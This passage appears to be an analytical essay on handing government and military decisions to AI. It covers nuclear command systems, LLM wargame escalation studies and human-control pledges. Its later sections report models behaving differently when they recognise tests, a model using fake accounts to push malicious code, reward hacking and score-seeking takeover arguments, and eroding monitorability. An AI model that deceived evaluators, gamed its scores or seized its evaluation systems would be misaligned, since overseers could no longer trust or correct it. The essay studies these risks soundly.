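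According to people who worked on Perimeter, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radioactivity, pressure and ground tremors of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command missiles, which carried no warheads but would broadcast launch orders to the surviving weapons as they flew across the country.

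By these accounts, Soviet leaders considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. According to other descriptions, Perimeter could launch by itself, and Russia has never published enough to settle the matter. Even if the officers were part of the system, those who had lost contact with everyone else would have had little information besides the machine's sensor readings.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who trusted the system could wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Rivalry certainly produced Perimeter, and no treaty limited it. But if Yarynich was right, the Soviet Union automated part of the retaliation that would follow its leaders' deaths to give them more time to think during a crisis.

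To deal with the same danger, each new British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The United States also built command missiles, but people had to launch them.

### Five seconds in Chicago

Financial firms compete in thousandths of a second, and they have taken people out of almost all individual trades. On 6 May 2010 an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. For example, if their trading raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would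 sell 4,500 a minute instead of 900, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

The Dow Jones share index fell to about 9% below its previous close, more than half of that within about five minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Futures prices steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and a few sold for a penny.

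The five-second pause helped because it interrupted everyone's programs at once. It was too short for anyone to deliberate. Some firms had already stopped trading on their own, and according to the US regulators' joint report, this made the crash worse by leaving fewer buyers.

Regulators then introduced five-minute pauses in trading any large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes, and later tightened the "circuit breakers" that halt the whole market. In March 2020 these stopped US share trading for 15 minutes on four days, which gave people time to think. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

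A trading firm that slowed down alone would have lost money to its rivals. The firms accepted limits because an exchange and a regulator could impose the same ones on all of them. Two states whose automated systems are attacking each other's networks have no authority above them that can stop both.

### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested what might happen if machines made the decisions in a crisis. In each simulation, one of five language models of that period ran eight invented countries, choosing their actions from a list of 27 over 14 turns. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

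In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time, choosing among 30 options adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one move and make another. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's move with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

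In nine games the models had no explicit deadline, and in the other twelve they knew which turn would be the last. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
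| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, through accidents |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore its threats. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Both of its all-out wars began when the simulation made an already extreme move more severe. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

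This result supports the rivalry view less strongly than it seems to, because the deadlines in these games did not limit the time to think. A model could reason at length even on the last turn, but the losing side was running out of chances. The result therefore applies more to a government that fears permanent defeat, as officials do in *AI 2027*, than to one with ten minutes to answer a warning. Payne also cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

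Some reports have made the results sound worse than they were. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* says models in research from King's College London, where Payne works, resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of simulated crises. In Payne's paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling, which can mean no more than putting forces on alert.

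### The same question, asked five times

Models seem more restrained when they answer a single question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every version five times. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using the weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

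The length of Payne's games explains part of the difference. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games. Payne's rates were more than twice that. Perhaps having an opponent to beat made the models more willing to use them.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. A minister who disliked the advice could ask again, and one who asked only once wouldn't know how easily it might have been different.

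The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. A difference caused by language is harder to defend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same history of a conflict between two invented countries and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

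A simulated leader can reveal faults like these before a government relies on the system, but it can't show what people would do with its advice. It has nothing to lose and may treat the simulated crisis as a game. Several of the models in Touchent's study refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

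Few studies compare models with humans. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had officials play the scenarios they gave to models. These experiments also put a machine in charge from the start, so they can't test whether speed would lead a government to do that, but they are better evidence of what could happen if it did.

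### Dilemmas between rivals

The two-state delegation game at a 5% risk of failure is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. A nuclear confrontation is often closer to Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but the worst result for both is that neither does.

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dilemmas, usually with copies of the same model on both sides. In one, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

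The models reached the outcome with the highest combined benefit 61% of the time across all the dilemmas. The rate was 77% in the Chicken games but only 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemmas, where it ranged from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. More capable models didn't consistently do better. Which supplier a government chooses could therefore matter a great deal, but the government can't choose its rival's supplier.

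Stating the payoffs as numbers made the models' choices more selfish on average. This is a little worrying, since a defence ministry might well give its system a table of such numbers.

Cobben and colleagues also tried several remedies on six of the models. Adding a trusted mediator, which privately recommended a move to each side, raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Contracts and messages helped slightly overall but backfired in Chicken. When one side indicated that it would swerve, the other often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. This suggests that reassuring a rival that you will back down can be dangerous if it makes the rival bolder. A hotline between two automated systems wouldn't necessarily calm a crisis, and it's hard to think of a mediator that Washington and Beijing would both trust.

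### Promises to keep people in control

Leaders have so far preferred to keep nuclear decisions for themselves. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised this in some form. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted saying so publicly until then.

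The following month, the US defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy. A 2023 bill that would have barred spending on launches without meaningful human control never passed.

Donald Trump and Xi extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese wording was looser. Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua,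 cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or which operations count as major. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin the same day promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date for them, and Putin said nobody would have to comply.

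These promises are weak evidence of restraint, because they ask governments to give up something none of them is known to want. Weapons for which delegation would be useful provide better evidence. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael told senators in May 2026 that the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons "absolutely" needed updating, partly because of what an adversary could do. He mentioned a planned space-based interceptor that he hoped would hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. If detection took 30 seconds and the interceptor needed 50 to reach the missile, ten seconds would remain for any human decision.

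Congress is considering both limits on autonomous military systems and support for them. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The same bill would let the Pentagon set up a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The bill cleared the Senate Armed Services Committee in June but wasn't yet law in early December.

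### Why a president can wait and a substation can't

States have been able to keep people involved in nuclear decisions mainly because they made waiting survivable. Suppose launching on a false alarm would do a country 100 units of harm, and waiting through a real attack would add L units to the harm from the attack by destroying weapons the country could have fired. Launching at once is better only if the probability that the warning is real exceeds 100/(100 + L). If all the country's missiles sit in silos that the enemy can destroy, L might be 100, and the threshold is 50%. If it has submarines at sea that can retaliate days later, L might fall to 5, and it should wait unless it is more than 95% sure the warning is real.

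Leaders have other reasons to keep the launch decision themselves. They fear that their own forces might fire without permission, which is why the United States put coded locks on many of its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. They also can't test an automated launch system in a real nuclear war. The time pressure remains, though, because the United States still keeps missiles ready to launch before incoming warheads arrive. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. A president in that position would still decide whether to launch, but would depend almost entirely on the machines that produced the blip.

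The same reasoning supports letting a machine decide whether to isolate a single substation. If disconnecting it by mistake does 1 point of harm and letting the malicious software through does 50, the machine should disconnect it whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above about 2%. Requiring a person to approve each disconnection would add delay and prevent very little harm, because an operator can close the breakers again.

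The decision to strike back is much more like a nuclear one. A mistaken strike could start a war, and the cabinet can still retaliate next week, when it knows more about who attacked. Ministers therefore have little reason to delegate this decision for the sake of speed, unless a counterattack is the only way to stop the damage.

An automatic defence can turn into an attack. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes how American and Chinese experts fear this could happen. One country's defensive system responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for a deliberate attack and retaliates before officials have worked out what happened. Two of those experts want firm limits, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution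 would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the phrase for very different arrangements. Neither government has adopted the proposals. A defensive system confined to its own country's network would be safer still, though it couldn't disable the attacking computers.

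Shutting down the north falls somewhere between disconnecting a substation and striking back, and how long ministers can wait to decide depends on what they prepared. In December 2015 hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored the supply within about six hours, largely by switching equipment by hand. The old manual controls let Ukraine's grid recover after an attack, roughly as submarines let a nuclear power retaliate after a first strike. If the cabinet has spare transformers and crews who can run the network without computers, it can risk keeping the north connected for another hour, but if it sold the spares and let the crews go, it has twenty minutes to decide.

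## Could a handover be tested beforehand and reversed afterward?

Spare transformers and crews who can work the switches by hand give a cabinet more time during an attack, and would also let it take the grid back from a machine that performed badly. The handover and human-primacy views differ most over whether people could also take back a whole government. If people could test a machine properly before giving it authority, and remove it if the tests turned out to be wrong, a handover would be like hiring a senior official on probation. If they could do neither, they might have only one chance to choose well.

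### What a clean test proves

A tester has to predict how a machine will behave in office from how it behaves in a test, where it has no real power to abuse. A system that behaves well only when it suspects that people are checking would score the same as a trustworthy one if it recognised the test.

AI models now often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

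The figure could greatly weaken the evidence from a clean result, although a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or behave differently because of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests. If every test is informative, the tester can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. If only the 40 tests in which it never considered whether it was being tested are informative, that limit rises to about 7%.

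Some of the best evidence on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers weakened patterns inside the model that were linked to fake or suspicious content. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then misbehaved more in some cases, but still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests therefore explained only part of its improvement.

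That argument has continued with newer models. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Later models have behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training has improved or because the models notice that they are being tested.

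*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Voters who interviewed a candidate like Alexander's AI president might therefore hear all the right answers and learn little about what it would do.

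Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It would help with the plot if the prompt said it would be graded and it could clearly see a grader. This is little comfort for a government, because politics has many grades of its own, such as approval ratings and growth figures, and a system with this fault might behave worst where the public used them to judge results.

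### Christiano's argument about high scores

Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described machines pursuing whatever people can measure, gave a more urgent version of the argument in the November 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

Companies train an AI system by setting it an enormous number of tasks, scoring the results and reinforcing whatever led to high scores. Honest work leads to high scores, but so does cheating that the scorer misses. Christiano concludes that this training produces systems that pursue the score itself and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get it. Penalties for cheating don't reliably solve this, because a system sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

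A weak system can do little harm this way, but a very capable one might score highest by taking control of whatever does the scoring. Christiano thinks OpenAI's agents came close to this in the Hugging Face break-in, when they ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation. He thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, with the main differences being that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely. He expects AI to speed up AI research enough to produce far more capable systems within a year or two, and he doesn't think developers can yet rely on any of the available fixes.

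Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, though he hopes they will be more careful. In an interview that Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. In September he had estimated 4% for one year and 15% for three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Between the two estimates he had seen alarming new evidence, including AI's progress in mathematics. He says that any such number is a subjective opinion.

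Mowshowitz takes the warning seriously but suggests several reasons why the pursuit of scores might not lead to a takeover. For example, a system that had secured its reward might have no further use for power, or the risks might deter it. The first seems less likely for a machine in government, because it would keep receiving scores as long as it governed and might act to protect them.

Developers might also find a better way to train models. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a method from the company Goodfire that uses signals from inside a model to reward it for solving a problem in the right way. The method sharply reduced cheating, but so far Goodfire has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

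### Signs of improvement

Some of the newest models do cheat much less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a benchmark that gives AI agents opportunities to cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. The size of the gap suggests that developers can get rid of most such cheating, at least in situations that resemble the tests.

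Gray Swan points out that even a low rate of cheating adds up. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them. Each instance may also do more harm as models become more capable. If a new model misbehaves a quarter as often but does ten times the damage each time, the expected damage is 2.5 times as large.

This is how Anthropic could call one model its best aligned so far and also say it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, as Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported in April 2026. In August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively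 agrees but complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides such ratings by feel.

Tests can still stop people from appointing an unsuitable machine. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI had to withdraw what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. People can also keep checking a machine after they appoint it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats trust as depending on audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after something goes wrong.

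But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Paul Christiano predicts that people will soon find much of AI development too hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*). A government that relied on AI reviewers would have to establish that they were trustworthy too.

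### Three kinds of reversibility

The weaker the tests, the more a government needs to be able to reverse a delegation. A delegation is legally reversible if someone has the legal power to end it. It is practically reversible if people or another system can take over the work, and politically reversible if those with the legal power are willing to use it and strong enough to succeed.

A parliament with the legal power to reverse a handover might still be unable or unwilling to use it. It could repeal the law that lets a machine run the power grid, but have nobody to run the grid afterward. Or it could have plenty of engineers, but a majority that is reluctant to remove the machine because its popular budgets helped them win their seats. In RAND's committee model, AI members could even vote on their own removal.

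The Netherlands reversed its move to voting machines. In 2006, when most Dutch voters used them, campaigners showed that someone could tamper with the results. The government returned to paper ballots and pencils within about two years. The reversal was possible because the government had the legal authority, the public had lost confidence in the machines, and volunteers still knew how to count paper ballots.

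The cost of removing a machine also determines how badly it can behave before ministers act. Suppose the country would lose $2 billion while the grid operator recruited and trained people to replace its machine. Ministers who cared only about money would keep the machine even if it were wasting $1.5 billion. If dependence raised the cost of removing it to $10 billion, they would tolerate much more waste.

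### What people forget

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* gives some idea of how quickly skills might fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

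The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Three months is too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice. The result is a reason to watch for lost skill in government, but it can't be used to estimate how fast ministers would lose theirs.

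Stephen Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that different skills fade at different rates. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off some of the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. If government is similar, a minister who had relied on a machine for years would still know how to chair a meeting and sign an order, but might be slower to notice that the information given to the cabinet made no sense.

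### The Pentagon tries to leave

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be for a government to drop a supplier, even with the law on its side. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Its 2024 contract already contained the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that later caused the dispute, and the Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025 on much the same terms. That autumn, according to Ball, Emil Michael decided the terms were too onerous and tried to renegotiate them (Mounk and Ball).

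The defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. The department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

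On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the ban by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Karen Henderson objected that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk for enforcing terms the government disliked. In August a California court had set aside the parallel designation, which rested on a narrower law that applies only when an adversary is involved.

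The Pentagon still hadn't finished removing Claude nearly seven months after the announcement. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the ruling allowed the removal to continue. The court accepted the department's preference for a clean break over the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, so even finding out where the department depended on the model would have taken time. This was a fairly easy case, because the department wanted AI without Anthropic's restrictions and could look for another supplier, rather than trying to give the work back to people.

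The ruling also points to a difficulty with any governing machine. Somebody has to be able to correct its faults, but whoever can do that can also change what it does. If the company alone can retrain the machine, the company shares in governing, but if the president alone can retrain it, the president can remove its restraints.

### The central bank comparison

Central banks are the obvious model for a limited handover, because legislatures can take back their powers. The British government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders, which lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. New Zealand's parliament added employment to its central bank's inflation mandate in 2018 and removed it again in 2023. The European Central Bank is harder to redirect, because its mandate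 is in a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees.

A central bank is easier to supervise than a governing machine would be. It has a narrow task, a separate agency usually measures inflation, and plenty of outside economists could replace its staff. If the cabinet's machine also supplied the figures used to judge its performance, ministers would lack that independent measure.

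Reversibility has drawbacks even for central banks. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, and inflation passed 80% in 2022. If a good government can take back a power, so can a bad one, which creates a conflict for the handover view. Alexander wants machine soldiers partly to stop elected leaders from becoming dictators. If a simple majority in Congress could switch them off, a would-be dictator with a majority could do so, but if nobody could, the country would be stuck with any fault in them.

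A constitution could make the machine easier to switch off than to redirect. For example, a simple majority might be able to switch it off, while changing its aims would take two thirds of the legislature and a year's delay. A dictator could then remove the machine but couldn't quickly turn it against the public. This works only if the country can defend and run itself without the machine.

### Four safeguards

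| Safeguard | What it preserves | Main cost | If a rival doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The legal power to stop | Repeated votes and uncertainty | Legislatures will probably keep renewing |
| Staged authority | The chance to find faults while they are small | Slower benefits | Strong pressure to skip stages |
| Parallel human capacity | The practical ability to stop | Salaries and some worse decisions | Holds up well |
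| Minimum human participation | People with the standing to object | Delay and some worse decisions | Depends on who sets the pace |

A delegation with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it. But the US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent and kept renewing others until 2020. A legislature that would face blackouts if it let a machine's authority lapse has even more reason to renew. The term also has to be short. METR found in November 2026 that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the length would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so legislators could be renewing the authority of a machine very different from the one they had approved.

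Staged authority gives a machine small, correctable decisions first and larger ones only after it has done well. OpenAI proposes a similar approach to increasing capability, with proof of safeguards at each threshold. The cabinet's system could start with decisions about single substations. To be 95% confident that the system makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 decisions, the cabinet would need to see about 3,000 decisions without a serious mistake. That might take a year for substations, but it would take 3,000 years for regional shutdowns if the cabinet considers one a year. Staged authority therefore provides the least evidence about the rare decisions that matter most politically.

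Governments in a race will also want to skip stages. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Christiano sees risks in not using AI when other companies and countries do, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also worries that somebody could steal a powerful system while its developer is holding it back for safety. The developer would then have lost time and gained a rival with the same system, so a pause depends partly on better security.

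Parallel human capacity means keeping people who can do the machine's work, and they need real practice. If analysts who are right 80% of the time handle a randomly chosen tenth of routine intrusions, and a machine that is right 95% of the time handles the rest, overall accuracy falls to 93.5%. That is a modest loss in exchange for decisions that people can correct, though a hospital might find it too high. Rivalry can even help to justify accepting it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. A defence ministry has the same reason to keep analysts who can work without the machine.

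A rule on minimum human participation could require a certain number of elected people to approve a decision, or reserve a fixed share of a committee's seats for them. Such a rule keeps people in a position to object, and a public used to seeing them decide may be quicker to notice when they stop. But ministers can satisfy the rule by signing everything, so they also need time, their own staff and a realistic alternative to choose.

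Competition gives governments a reason to drop such a rule, much as it gives the company in Ball's essay a reason to drop its managers. Governments would probably abandon a requirement that ministers approve each countermeasure against malicious software at the first fast attack, but a requirement that ministers debate and vote on the budget could last much longer.
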